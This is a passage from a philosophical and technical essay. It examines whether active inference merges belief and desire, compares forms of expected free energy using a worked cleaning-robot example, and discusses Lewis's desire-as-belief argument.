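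He concludes that existing proposals for solving the dark-room problem within predictive coding either fail to fit the evidence or require too much computation. He objects to the claim that prediction is enough by itself, but he doesn't conclude that a system built on prediction must lack motivation. He thinks real organisms might embody motivational states in many ways that are consistent with an idealised principle such as Friston's.

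### Defending a single state

The philosopher Andy Clark responds to these worries in *Beyond desire?* (2019). He accepts that a single construct plays the role of both belief and desire. On his view, desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape the brain's predictions, some of which can cause action. To want a glass of water, for example, is to predict that one is drinking it now. The prediction produces errors, and drinking removes them.

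Junker and colleagues report that Clark calls these predictions counterfactual, because they concern what the agent would observe if it acted. This could be a way to deny that belief and desire face the same mismatch. "If I reach out, I will be holding the glass" is consistent with having an empty hand, so seeing the empty hand gives the agent no reason to drop the prediction. But the conditional doesn't move anyone to reach. Knowing what would happen if they set off a fire alarm doesn't usually lead people to set it off. The unconditional prediction "I am already holding the glass" can produce an error that drives movement, but it is false, and the agent has to protect it from the evidence. Clark therefore needs both predictions, the conditional one for accuracy and the unconditional one for motivation.

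*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* makes the related claim that goals are beliefs about the future. A flat battery at noon doesn't contradict a full one at six o'clock, so the robot can believe the first and have the second as its goal. But the robot also makes forecasts about six o'clock. If it learns that the charger is broken, it should lower its estimate of the chance that the battery will be full by then, but keep a full battery as its goal. The conflict between the premises returns as soon as the robot has evidence about the future. The patient's case already had this form, since her expectation and her desire are both about whether she will recover.

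Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply to Sun and Firestone in *Controlled Optimism* (2020). They argue that a state's direction of fit is "a constant negotiation, rather than set in stone", and depends on how confident the agent is that its actions can bring about what it expects. Their example is a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths and has this as her goal. When she discovers that she isn't very good, she revises the expectation, which changes from something like a goal into something like a belief.

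This mostly challenges the premise that desires should survive contrary evidence, and it's true that people abandon goals. But the example treats the child's opinion of her ability and her wish to be good at maths as the same thing. She could lower her opinion after a bad test and want to be good more than ever, which keeps many students working. Even if one state changed from goal to belief, it would have one role before the test and the other after it. That is consistent with the argument, which rules out a state that plays both roles at once.

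The theory also has to explain what sets the precision of each prediction. Junker and colleagues warn that if the agent adjusts precision as it sees fit, the theory has explained the agent's choices by assuming another chooser inside it. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that some predictions about the body are precise from birth, that repetition makes habits precise, and that children take on expectations from parents and peers. On their account, a hunger striker's political expectations temporarily become more precise than those about her body, and an agent is more likely to adopt a goal when it reduces errors better than expected. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, likewise start from the idea that some predictions take priority over others.

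Sun and Firestone object that the theory still relies on desires, because a prediction is optimistic only in relation to what the agent wants. Predicting a day of solitary meditation is optimistic for an ascetic but not for someone who would rather feast with friends. This objection seems only half right, because a modeller can give an agent a list of precise expectations without calling any of them optimistic. Van de Cruys and colleagues claim that the agent's behaviour must follow once the modeller has specified the organism and its starting expectations, which would be testable. But for most human behaviour, a modeller can only compile such a list by first finding out what people want, and the result contains the same information as a list of desires.

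Junker and colleagues also object that an agent with two incompatible options and equally precise predictions about both seems to have no way to choose between them, like the donkey that starves between two identical bales of hay. They reject the reply that random noise would break the tie, because the options would then no longer be equal. This objection may matter for a theory of human intention, but it's a weak objection to a design. A robot can choose between two equally good chargers at random, and a robot with separate beliefs and desires would have to do the same.

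### Models with and without desires

All these defences assume that active inference uses a single state as both belief and desire. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer cast doubt on this by distinguishing models of movement from models of decisions. Adams and colleagues' account of movement, for example, can explain how an arm reaches a mug without a term for why the person wants coffee. A model of decisions has to explain why the agent chose the mug over the glass, and it contains terms that function as desires. An agent in such a model can believe that it is in one state and favour plans that lead to another. Smith and his colleagues can therefore accept every premise of the argument from direction of fit, while denying only that it applies to active inference models of decisions.

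Junker and colleagues similarly distinguish two versions of predictive processing, which they think both defenders and critics have confused. In the optimistic version, the agent predicts that it is already well fed and warm, resists contrary evidence, and acts until the prediction is true. In the preference version, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and colleagues, the agent compares plans by their expected free energy. Junker and colleagues argue that the preference version fits the "Humean" view, named after David Hume, that action requires both beliefs and desires and that only desires motivate.

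Their evidence is the structure of the models. Table A holds what the agent expects to observe in each state, table B holds how each plan changes the state, and table C holds the outcomes the agent prefers. The agent uses A and B to work out what each plan would probably lead to, and C to judge how good that would be. In standard versions, the equations for learning A and B from experience don't change C.

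Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but lives where everything is blue. Suppose it starts by counting one imaginary sighting of each colour and then sees blue 98 times. It now expects blue with a probability of 99/100, but if the preferred probability of red in C was 0.9 at the start, it is still 0.9. The agent still wants red while expecting blue, so Byrnes's point counts against the optimistic version but not against this one.

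Some active inference researchers would still call the contents of C beliefs. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's 2022 textbook, which Junker and colleagues quote, describes a preference as a belief about what the agent expects to do and encounter. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this literature is a technical term for a probability distribution, so calling C a belief doesn't settle its direction of fit, which depends on how the agent uses and revises the distribution. This seems right, and it makes part of the dispute verbal, since two people could agree on every equation in the model and still disagree about whether to call C a belief.

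Some proponents also claim that the free energy principle rules out desires, goals or rewards in any model. Junker and colleagues reply that it might exclude desires if it describes the mechanisms inside an organism. But if the principle is only the claim that every organism behaves *as if* it minimised free energy, those mechanisms could include desires or anything else that produces this behaviour.

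But keeping beliefs and desires in separate tables doesn't guarantee that they are separate states. Sajid and colleagues' agents learn to prefer the outcomes they find they can reach, and they update C the way they update A, by counting observations. If the blue-and-red agent did this, it might start with nine imaginary sightings of red and one of blue. After 98 real sightings of blue, its preferred probability for red would fall from 0.9 to 9/108, or about 0.08, so it would come to prefer what it usually sees.

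Junker and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent staying in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, keeps a tally, and happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. It concludes that it likes spaghetti, orders it more often, and eats it happily for the rest of its life. The agent can't tell after one bite whether it likes a dish, as a person could, because its tally records only what it ate and not whether the food was good. It also can't easily come to want one dish while expecting another, because it learns both from the same evidence.

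They argue from this that predictive processing can't both stay simple and explain the whole mind. If it uses only predictions and Bayesian updating, it has few constructs but can't explain how people's desires change independently of their beliefs. If it adds preferences that are learned in their own way, it can explain more, but it then resembles reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory, which already represent value separately.

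The dilemma is convincing for *same state*, but Junker and colleagues slightly overstate what escaping it requires when they say that learning values will probably need a rule other than Bayes'. An agent could use Bayes' rule to estimate which dishes it likes if it had a signal for pleasure and counted that signal instead of its orders. It would need different evidence for its preferences, but not necessarily a different rule. The main conclusion still holds, because the signal would have to come from somewhere other than the agent's predictions about the menu. A defender could also keep much of the mathematical simplicity by writing beliefs and preferences as the same kind of object. That would be *same units*, which the argument from direction of fit doesn't affect.

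Having few constructs may not be efficient either. Klein (2020), in the unpublished letter *Predictive Processing*, notes that on this theory the brain saves bandwidth by passing only errors upwards. Suppose someone opens her front door and sees an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that her prediction was wrong, her brain needs many guesses to identify the animal. If the signal contains enough detail to identify the elephant, the brain might as well have sent the image. Klein accepts that saving bandwidth can be worth the extra guesses, as in some kinds of motor control, but doubts that it is when a lion is approaching.

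### Goals, delusions and addictions

Delusions are a problem for defining a goal as a belief too rigid to revise. A man who is certain that his neighbours are poisoning his tap water may keep believing it whatever the tests show, but he doesn't try to make it true. He buys bottled water, because the belief combines with his desire not to be poisoned just as a well-founded belief would.

Biases cause a similar problem. Van de Cruys and colleagues treat overconfidence as part of the useful optimism that gets people to act, and cite the finding that most people rate their own competence above average. But a driver who is sure he is excellent sees no gap between his skill and his expectation, so he has no reason to practise, unlike a driver who wants to be excellent and knows he isn't. Van de Cruys and colleagues also cite evidence that depressed people are more realistic and less motivated.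 This fits their view, but it equally fits an agent with separate beliefs and desires, because a person who maximises expected utility also has less reason to try when she thinks success is unlikely.

Proponents' best example of a state that is both a belief and a desire is the placebo effect. A confident expectation of pain relief changes responses as far down as the spinal cord, and the effect varies when experimenters change how confident people are. This is good evidence that some expectations fulfil themselves, but not that wanting is a kind of expecting. The relief depends on how confidently a patient expects it, and a patient in severe pain may badly want relief but have no confidence in the pill.

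The definition fits addiction somewhat better. A person's rigid prediction that she will take a drug could explain why she keeps taking it when she no longer expects to enjoy it. Yon and colleagues describe this pattern, and cite evidence that separate mechanisms underlie what addicted people expect to enjoy and what they feel driven to do. But suppose the person wants to stop and expects to relapse. If her goal and her expectation are both rigid predictions, we can't tell from their rigidity which one is the goal. Yon and colleagues see a similar difficulty in obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect.

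Goals also don't have to be rigid, so rigidity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a goal. For example, a thirsty person gives up the goal of drinking from a tap as soon as she learns that the water is contaminated, and she may do so faster than she would revise many of her ordinary beliefs.

Besides rigidity and the special connection between precise bodily predictions and movement, Van de Cruys and colleagues propose that an agent has expectations about when to resolve an error by acting and when to resolve it by updating. A designer could build these expectations into the cleaning robot. It would need one entry that makes it drive to the charger when its battery is flat, and another that makes it correct its map when it meets a bare wall. Those entries would sort its predictions into desires, which it acts to fulfill, and beliefs, which it revises.

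## Goals written as probabilities in planning

Smith and colleagues' models of decisions and the version of predictive processing that Junker and colleagues think fits the Humean view both contain desires. In both, the agent chooses plans by their expected free energy, which compares the outcomes it predicts with the outcomes it prefers and gives a plan a better score if the agent would learn more from it. Variational free energy can't score a plan by itself, because it compares an estimate with an observation that the agent has already made, whereas a plan leads to observations that it hasn't made yet.

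These models represent beliefs and desires as separate states, but both are probabilities, so the models merge them in the sense of *same units*. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, that merger only changes the notation. Agents in these models instead minimize expected free energy, which can lead to different choices.

### The place of the preferences in the model

Junker and colleagues describe table A for observations, B for the effects of actions and C for preferences. A standard discrete model also has a table D, which gives the agent's beliefs about the initial state. Multiplying entries from A, B and D gives the probability of any sequence of states and observations, given the agent's actions, so these three tables make up the generative model. Champion, Bowman and colleagues point out in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* that C is not part of this model. A, B and D already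 imply a probability for each observation, and the preferred probability is usually different.

Many papers write both an agent's predictions and its preferences as *P*(*o*), which has often hidden the difference between them. Champion and colleagues quote a 2019 paper in which Parr and Friston equate an agent's preferences with the evidence for its model and compare the agent to a "crooked scientist" who designs experiments to confirm what he already believes. To avoid the confusion, Champion and colleagues call the predictions a forecast distribution and the preferences a target distribution.

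In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) thinks the separate table of preferences is "not a deep feature of active inference". He cites a version in which the preferred outcomes are the agent's own predictions, averaged over its possible actions. This might suit a fish, which expects to be in water because fish that spent much time elsewhere left few descendants. A robot has no such evolutionary history. If it made half its trips to a charger that works 90 per cent of the time and half to one that works 60 per cent of the time, its average predicted probability of being charged would be 75 per cent, and that would become its preference regardless of what its owner wanted.

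### Two forms of the score

Let *Q*(*x* | *a*) and *Q*(*o* | *a*) be the states and observations that the agent predicts if it follows plan *a*, and let *C*(*o*) be the preferred probability of an observation. The first form of expected free energy is

G(*a*) = KL( *Q*(*o* | *a*) ‖ *C*(*o*) ) + Σ *Q*(*x* | *a*) · H[ *P*(*o* | *x*) ]

H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. The first term, called risk, measures the mismatch between predicted and preferred outcomes. The second, called ambiguity, measures how unpredictable observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state.

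The other form is

G(*a*) = −Σ *Q*(*o* | *a*) · ln *C*(*o*) − Σ *Q*(*o* | *a*) · KL( *Q*(*x* | *o*, *a*) ‖ *Q*(*x* | *a*) )

Its first term is the average surprise of outcomes, measured by the agent's preferences instead of its predictions. The second term subtracts the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects observations to change its estimate of the hidden state. In both forms, the best plan has the lowest score.

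The two forms are equal because the entropy of the predicted outcomes has exactly two sources. One is the agent's uncertainty about the state, which it can reduce by observing the outcome. The other is randomness in the outcomes a state produces, from which the agent learns nothing. The first form penalizes the plan for the randomness, and the second rewards it for the learning.

In many models, a plan also scores better if it would teach the agent about the tables themselves. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) includes this as an additional information gain about the parameters that link states to observations.

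### A choice between two chargers

Suppose the cleaning robot can make one trip before the day ends. Its owner has set its preferences at 0.9 for ending up charged and 0.1 for ending up uncharged. The robot knows where one charger is, but that charger's worn contacts work only nine times in ten, at random. It could instead try a corridor it has never visited. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the corridor having a charger, and any charger there would certainly work.

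At the known charger, the predicted outcomes match the preferred ones, so the mismatch is 0. The ambiguity is the entropy of a 90/10 split, 0.325 nats, so the score is 0.325. The other form gives the same result because the average surprise under the preferences is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 and the information gain is 0.

In the corridor, the average surprise under the preferences is much higher, at 0.6 × 0.105 + 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.984. But the visit would show the robot whether a charger is there, which provides 0.673 nats of information. The score is 0.984 − 0.673 = 0.311, slightly lower than 0.325, so the robot drives down the corridor.

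The agent has no later decision in which to use what it learns. An agent that maximised expected utility would go to the known charger, because a 90 per cent chance of being charged is better than 60 per cent, however much it values a charge.

If the owner sets the preferences at 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the robot goes to the known charger too.

| Preference for being charged | Plan | Average surprise under preferences | Information gain | Score |
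|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Known charger | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 | Corridor | 0.984 | 0.673 | 0.311 |
| 0.99 | Known charger | 0.470 | 0 | 0.470 |
| 0.99 | Corridor | 1.848 | 0.673 | 1.175 |

Many active inference agents choose each plan with a probability proportional to *e* to the power of minus its score, so they don't always take the plan with the lowest score. A robot that chooses this way would take the corridor just over half the time with a preference of 0.9, and still about a third of the time with a preference of 0.99.

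### The rate of exchange between knowing and getting

Without the information term, the agent would maximize expected utility, with ln *C*(*o*), the logarithm of the preferred probability, as the utility. If the preferred probabilities are 0.9 for being charged and 0.1 for not being charged, being charged is worth 2.20 nats (ln 9) more. The known charger's advantage of 30 percentage points is then worth 0.659 nats, slightly less than the corridor's 0.673 nats of information. If the preferred probability of being charged is 0.99, being charged is worth 4.60 nats more, and the same 30 points are worth 1.38 nats.

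The number that sets the robot's goal also determines how much of its chance of reaching that goal the robot will give up for information. To get the corridor's information, a robot with a preference of 0.9 would give up as much as 31 percentage points of its chance of being charged, while one with a preference of 0.99 would give up only 15. The robot's choice switches at a preference of about 0.904, and few owners would realise that typing 0.91 instead of 0.9 could change where it goes.

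The walker with the umbrella could double all her utilities without changing any choice, but if the robot's owner doubles the gap of 2.20 nats, the preferred probability rises from 0.9 to about 0.988 and the robot goes to the known charger instead.

Defenders of active inference often say that it avoids a weight that other methods need. A designer in reinforcement learning, where agents learn to maximise a reward signal, usually has to decide how much exploration counts against reward. Sajid and colleagues claim in *Active Inference* that their framework has no such parameter, though they add that the precision of various priors plays an analogous role. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows where it is. If the designer makes the preferred probability of an outcome proportional to *e* raised to λ times its reward, minimising expected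 free energy amounts to maximising

expected reward + (1/λ) × expected information gain

With a reward of 1 for being charged and 0 otherwise, a preference of 0.9 corresponds to λ = 2.20, which gives each nat of information a weight of 0.46. A preference of 0.99 corresponds to λ = 4.60 and a weight of 0.22. The designer still sets this weight, but does so by choosing how sharp the preferences are.

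The score also depends on how the modeller describes the uncertainty. Suppose the known charger has a 0.1 probability of having a dead socket, rather than failing at random, and a visit would show whether the socket is dead. The robot's chance of being charged is still 0.9, but the uncertainty now counts as something to learn rather than as ambiguity, so the charger's score falls from 0.325 to 0. The robot would now choose this charger over the corridor. With a preference of 0.9, it would even choose this charger over one it knew to be perfect, which scores 0.105.

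This last choice follows from the first form of the score, though it looks perverse. Wei notes that when the agent can observe the state fully, the ambiguity term disappears and only the mismatch remains. The agent then tries to match its preferred distribution, so with a preference of 0.9 it favours a 90 per cent chance of being charged over certainty. The problem shrinks as the preference gets sharper. With a preference of 0.99, certain charging scores 0.010 and a 90 per cent chance scores 0.144.

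Information about the tables can also change the choice. Suppose the contacts do fail at random, but the robot has estimated their reliability from nine successes and one failure. One more trial would give it about 0.042 nats of information about the true rate. Counting this information lowers the known charger's score to 0.283, so the robot chooses it over the corridor. None of these changes would affect an agent that maximised expected utility on a single trip, since the chances of being charged are the same throughout.

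### Whether the score follows from minimising free energy

If the free energy principle required agents to minimise expected free energy, the rate of exchange would have a justification beyond the designer's choice. The usual argument is that an agent that minimises free energy must expect its plans to minimise it too. Since the agent doesn't know its future observations, it must average over them. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) describes the result as a prior belief that action sequences are more plausible when they minimise expected free energy. A plan's merit thus becomes the probability that the agent will follow it.

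Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept that one can extend free energy into the future, but deny that the result is expected free energy. They argue that a proper extension should keep two properties of the original. It should measure how far the agent's estimate, after an observation, lies from its model, and it should be an upper bound on surprise. Their candidate is the *free energy of the future*. With *C*(*o*, *x*) for the model biased towards preferred outcomes, and E for the average over what the agent predicts from the plan, the two quantities are

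free energy of the future = E[ ln *Q*(*x* | *o*) − ln *C*(*o*, *x*) ]

expected free energy = E[ ln *Q*(*x* | *a*) − ln *C*(*o*, *x*) ]

The free energy of the future differs from expected free energy in only one term, where it uses the agent's estimate after the observation and expected free energy uses the estimate before. The difference between these terms is the information gain, so expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus that gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is "present by construction" and doesn't come from variational inference.

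For the two chargers, with a preference of 0.9, the free energy of the future is 0.325 at the known charger and 0.984 in the corridor. These values are also the average surprise under the robot's preferences. Going down the corridor therefore lowers the robot's expected free energy but makes its expected surprise about three times as high, although the theory's original aim was to keep surprise low.

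Millidge and colleagues go further and say that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration. Whether it does depends on how the modeller writes the preferences into the biased model. In the calculation above, learning has no effect on the free energy. If the biased model instead assigns a probability of 0.9 to being charged, whether or not the corridor contains a charger, the corridor's figure rises to 1.66, because each nat of learning now adds to it. Either way, minimising the free energy of the future gives the agent no reason to explore.

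Millidge and colleagues propose replacing expected free energy with the *free energy of the expected future*, the KL divergence between an accurate model of what will happen and a biased model of what the agent wants. This objective still rewards gaining information, and it becomes ordinary free energy once an observation arrives, so one formula serves for both perceiving and planning. But it requires the agent to keep the two models separate. Millidge and colleagues count this as an advantage, since an agent with only a biased model could hardly make accurate predictions.

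The replacement can lead the robot to choose a worse charger. When the robot's preferences are over outcomes, the formula reduces to the mismatch term alone. The known charger with worn contacts then scores 0 and a perfect charger scores 0.105, so a robot with a preference of 0.9 would choose the worn one. Millidge and colleagues note that their formula also draws the agent towards states with less certain outcomes.

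In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) separated active inference into its methods for inferring the consequences of actions, scoring them and selecting an action. They showed that one can replace expected free energy with other scores and keep the rest. One of these scores is empowerment, which favours positions from which an agent's actions have many distinguishable effects. Because the other methods also work with different scores, they can't justify the choice of expected free energy.

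### Preferences over states and over observations

Champion and colleagues ask whether all the usual forms of expected free energy follow from one definition. Besides the two forms above, they consider one that measures the mismatch over hidden states instead of observations, and another that rearranges the same terms. They find that a definition based on observations yields all four forms, some only as upper bounds, but that nobody has rigorously justified this definition. A definition based on states has a justification but yields only two of the four.

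Deriving all four forms also restricts what an agent can prefer. An example from Champion and colleagues can be applied to a robot with an unreliable charging light. The light comes on 60 per cent of the time when the robot is charging and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't. Suppose the designer sets the preferred probability of seeing the light at 0.8. Even a robot that was always charging would see it only 60 per cent of the time. Solving for the preferred probabilities gives 2 for charging and −1 for not charging, neither of which is a valid probability.

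A designer can avoid this by choosing preferences over states and calculating the matching preferences over observations, but the two versions still behave differently. If the robot prefers to be charging with a probability of 0.9, the matching preference for seeing the light is 0.58. Charging is 2.20 nats better than not charging when scored by states, but only 0.06 nats better when scored by observations, where almost any chance to learn something would distract the robot from its charger. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) also warns against assuming that the two versions are interchangeable.

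Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer in this respect, but note that they can be hard to specify when a neural network learns its own hidden states, because the designer may not know which state represents "charged". She can usually still specify the preferred observation.

They stress that working active inference agents can use either version, since the difficulty lies in moving between them. They also describe how Friston and colleagues derived the formula in 2023 from statistical physics, for systems with almost no random fluctuations. In such systems, observations reveal the state, the different forms coincide, and the ambiguity term is redundant. Friston and colleagues keep the term in applications so that agents will seek out unambiguous situations. This is a sensible design choice, but the derivation doesn't require it and doesn't cover a robot with an unreliable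 light.

According to Champion and colleagues, the field now recognises that variational and expected free energy are very different, citing one of the 2023 papers by Friston and colleagues among others. An agent that uses both therefore minimises variational free energy when it perceives and expected free energy when it plans.

### Adding curiosity to the model as a prior

Kiefer defends the difference by treating expected free energy as a way to compute a prior over plans, which the agent then combines with evidence by ordinary variational inference. This is consistent, but it doesn't explain why the prior should have this form, since a modeller can choose any prior.

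De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, try to bring planning back under variational free energy. An earlier method had used one cost function for the parts of the model that concern the past and another for those that concern the future, which they found inelegant and awkward to program. They keep one cost function and change the model instead. They multiply the generative model by a preference prior, which favours wanted states, and by three "epistemic priors", which favour informative plans. They then prove that

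variational free energy = average expected free energy of the plans + complexity

where complexity measures how far the agent's final probabilities lie from those of the original generative model. Minimising the left-hand side makes plans with a low expected free energy more probable, unless they require large and costly departures from that model.

The epistemic priors make explicit what was implicit in expected free energy. One multiplies the weight of a plan by *e* to the power of the entropy of the states it leads to. The robot doesn't know what it will find in the corridor, so the corridor has an entropy of 0.673 and its weight almost doubles, to 1.96. The known charger has a weight of 1. A second prior then penalises states with unpredictable observations, which cuts the known charger's weight to 0.72. The third favours learning about the model's parameters.

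The epistemic priors are priors in an unusual sense, because they depend on *Q*, the distribution that the inference is meant to find, and so change as inference proceeds. An ordinary prior, like the robot's 80 per cent for the hall, is fixed before inference begins. The theorem is still useful to an engineer who wants one algorithm for both perceiving and planning. A later paper with the same title, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, 2026), reports experiments in which the epistemic priors led agents to seek information. But the theorem shows only that one can write curiosity into a model as a prior, not that minimising free energy produces curiosity.

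De Vries and colleagues also keep preferences in a separate factor, as de Vries did in his 2026 design, and the sharpness of that factor still sets the rate of exchange.

### What information is worth to later decisions

Minimising expected free energy might be a good approximation to something we already have reason to want, even if nothing requires agents to do it. Wei takes this approach and compares minimising expected free energy with the best possible policy for an agent that wants as much reward as possible over time but can't observe the state directly.

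Such an agent explores without a bonus for information. In the 1960s Ronald Howard defined the value of information as what a decision maker would pay to resolve an uncertainty before choosing. This value is never negative for someone who decides well, but it is zero if no answer would change the decision. Information from the corridor has no value in this sense on the robot's single trip.

The result changes if the robot has to charge on many trips. Suppose that nothing moves or wears out between trips. Always using the known charger gives an average of 0.9 charges a trip. If the robot tries the corridor first and finds a charger, every trip succeeds. If it doesn't find one, the first trip fails and it uses the known charger from then on. Over *N* trips, trying the corridor first gives an average of 0.96*N* − 0.36 charges, which is more than 0.9*N* when *N* is greater than 6. An agent that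 plans to use what it learns should therefore try the corridor first if it has at least seven trips ahead.

Standard active inference agents instead compare fixed sequences of actions, and predict later states as if they wouldn't update their beliefs along the way. Wei calls this open-loop planning. An open-loop agent that only maximised reward would never try the corridor, since no fixed sequence that includes it is as good as always using the known charger. Wei argues that the information term makes up for some of what open-loop planning misses.

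How well it does so depends on λ. With a preference of 0.9, the robot tries the corridor even on a single trip, which is right if it has seven or more trips ahead but a mistake if it has only one. With 0.99, it never tries the corridor, even with a hundred trips ahead. The information is worth more when the robot can use it more often, but the bonus is 0.673 nats in every case.

| Agent | Tries the corridor first if it has at least |
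|---|---|
| Maximises reward and plans to use what it learns | 7 trips |
| Maximises reward with fixed plans | never |
| Expected free energy with fixed plans, preference 0.9 | 1 trip |
| Expected free energy with fixed plans, preference 0.99 | never |
| Expected free energy, plans to use what it learns, preference 0.99 | 4 trips |

Wei proves a general result in the same direction. He derives upper bounds on how much reward an agent can lose compared with the best policy, and the bound is lower for expected free energy than for the open-loop agent without the information term. A lower upper bound doesn't guarantee that an agent does better, as the single trip shows. The proof also assumes that preferences are strong enough for reward to outweigh information, and that the agents expect to gain at least 2 nats of information at every step. The answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most 0.69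 nats, so the robot would have to learn at each step which of at least eight equally likely possibilities is true. Wei calls his assumptions conservative and says he made the second partly to make the mathematics work. He adds that in many environments uncertainty quickly disappears, and the three kinds of agent then behave almost alike.

He also explains how such an agent can become distracted. An agent that maximises reward generally benefits from being more certain, because it can choose better. But the information term adds nothing to the score when the agent already knows the answer, so the agent can score well by going where it is still uncertain, whether or not the answer matters.

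One remedy is to let the agent plan for what it will believe after each observation, as in a recursive version called sophisticated inference. The agent then values information correctly for later decisions, but Wei points out that the formula still adds the bonus on top of that value. The last robot in the table therefore tries the corridor with only four trips ahead, when it should do so only with seven or more.

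The effect shrinks as the preferences get sharper. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that in the limit of infinitely sharp preferences, with exact inference and known transition probabilities, the recursive version maximises reward over any finite number of steps, while the standard version does so for only one step. In that limit the weight on information, 1/λ, is zero, so the agent that provably collects the most reward no longer trades total reward for information.

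## What decision theory shows about tying value to probability

Active inference links wanting an outcome with expecting it. Philosophers have also considered linking desire with the belief that the outcome would be good. The argument from direction of fit doesn't rule this out. The patient whose treatment rarely works has little reason to expect a cure, but no reason to doubt that a cure would be good. So one state could be both her desire for a cure and her belief that a cure would be good.

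David Lewis tried to prove that this link fails too. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) defends the Humean view that only desires move people to act. Lewis describes a department choosing between Neiss, an affable old friend of one of the voters, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. The voter chooses Meane because she believes that hiring him would be good, which seems to go against what she wants. Lewis answers that she also has a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate. An opponent could reply that this cold desire is just her belief about what would be good, and Lewis's proof is an argument against that reply.

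### Lewis's proof

Lewis calls the opposing view Desire as Belief. It holds that, for any proposition *A*, a rational agent's utility for *A* equals the probability she gives to *A* being good:

U(*A*) = P(*A* is good)

Utilities here run from 0 to 1. If the voter is 50 per cent sure that Meane's getting the job would be good, she desires it to degree 0.5.

Lewis uses the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, which gives utilities to all propositions, not only to final outcomes. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that beliefs therefore affect utilities. For example, if the voter prefers Neiss and learns that Neiss is the more likely of the two to get the job, the news that one of them got it becomes more welcome.

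The simplest version of the proof comes from *Desire as belief II* (1996):

1. Before the voter knows whether *A* is true, her desire for *A* equals P(*A* is good).
2. If she learns that *A* is true and updates by Bayes' rule, her desire for *A* should equal P(*A* is good | *A*).
3. Learning that *A* is true doesn't change how much she desires *A*.
4. So P(*A* is good) = P(*A* is good | *A*), which means that whether *A* is true and whether *A* is good are independent.

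The voter has to satisfy this conclusion whatever she learns, but some evidence makes that impossible. Let *A* be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and suppose she finds four possibilities equally likely:

| | It would be good | It would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Meane doesn't get the job | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The probability that it would be good if Meane got the job is 1/2, and it is still 1/2 given that he gets it. A colleague who knows the result and the candidates' merits then tells her only that either Meane got the job or it would be good if he did. This rules out the bottom right cell and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The probability that it would be good is now 2/3, but given that Meane got the job it is still 1/2. According to Desire as Belief, her desire that he get the job should now be 2/3 and should fall to 1/2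 if she learns that he got it, but the third premise rules out that fall.

The gap can be much larger. If the two propositions had started out independent with a probability of 0.01 each, the colleague's remark would have raised the probability that hiring Meane would be good to about 0.50. The probability of this given that Meane got the job would have stayed at 0.01. Hájek and Pettit (2004) conclude in *Desire Beyond Belief* that weakening the thesis so that desire is only close to the belief, or proportional to it, wouldn't help. Only agents who are already certain about some of these matters escape the contradiction, and Lewis regards their cases as trivial.

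Lewis's proof is a problem for an agent whose desires are beliefs about value. It doesn't apply directly to active inference, because Clark identifies the desire for *A* with a prediction of *A*, not with a belief that *A* is good. The thermostat has no beliefs about whether 22° is good. One can also still write utilities as the logarithms of preferred probabilities, because that is a choice of units.

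### Whether learning something changes how much one wants it

Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, call the third premise Invariance and argue that Jeffrey's theory contradicts it. His utilities measure how welcome a piece of news would be. The news that *A* is either true or false is no news at all, so by convention its utility is 0, and Jeffrey's averaging rule gives

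P(*A*) · U(*A*) + P(not-*A*) · U(not-*A*) = 0

Suppose surviving the day is 100 units better than dying. For someone with an even chance of surviving, the news that she will survive is worth 50 and the news that she won't is worth −50. If her chance rises to 99 per cent, the good news is worth only 1 and the bad news is worth −99. Once she is certain to survive, the news that she will is worth 0. Bradley and Stefánsson add that the measure economists use behaves the same way, since nobody would pay much to bring about what is already the case.

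This is a good reply to the proof as Lewis stated it. But surviving remains 100 units better than dying, and Bradley and Stefánsson stress that learning something need not change the agent's ranking of possible worlds. A robot designer would probably care more about that ranking than about news value, because a robot with a full battery should still prefer a full battery to an empty one.

Lewis argued for Invariance by considering possibilities so specific that they include every fact about what is good. He says that if pain were the only good thing and everyone were about to suffer forever, that would be good, and that his actual opinion of pain doesn't affect this judgment. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that the argument works only if each possibility includes a claim about its own goodness. Someone can think that rain tomorrow would be good without having any view on whether it would be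 good for rain to be good.

*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List 2009) keeps both Invariance and Desire as Belief by separating factual propositions from evaluative ones. If the probability of each combination of facts and values is the probability of the facts multiplied by the probability of the values, no purely factual discovery can change what the agent believes is good. The voter's table has this structure, so learning that Meane got the job leaves the probability that this would be good at 1/2. The problem arises only with the colleague's remark, which mixes fact and value.

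Bradley and List don't claim that the separation is always possible. When facts and values are correlated, they think learning that *A* is true can naturally change how much the agent values *A*, so Invariance loses its appeal. Such correlations would be common for a household robot. If the owner moves the charger into the hall, the robot learns where the charger is and also gets evidence that the owner wants it there.

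### Letting "good" depend on the agent

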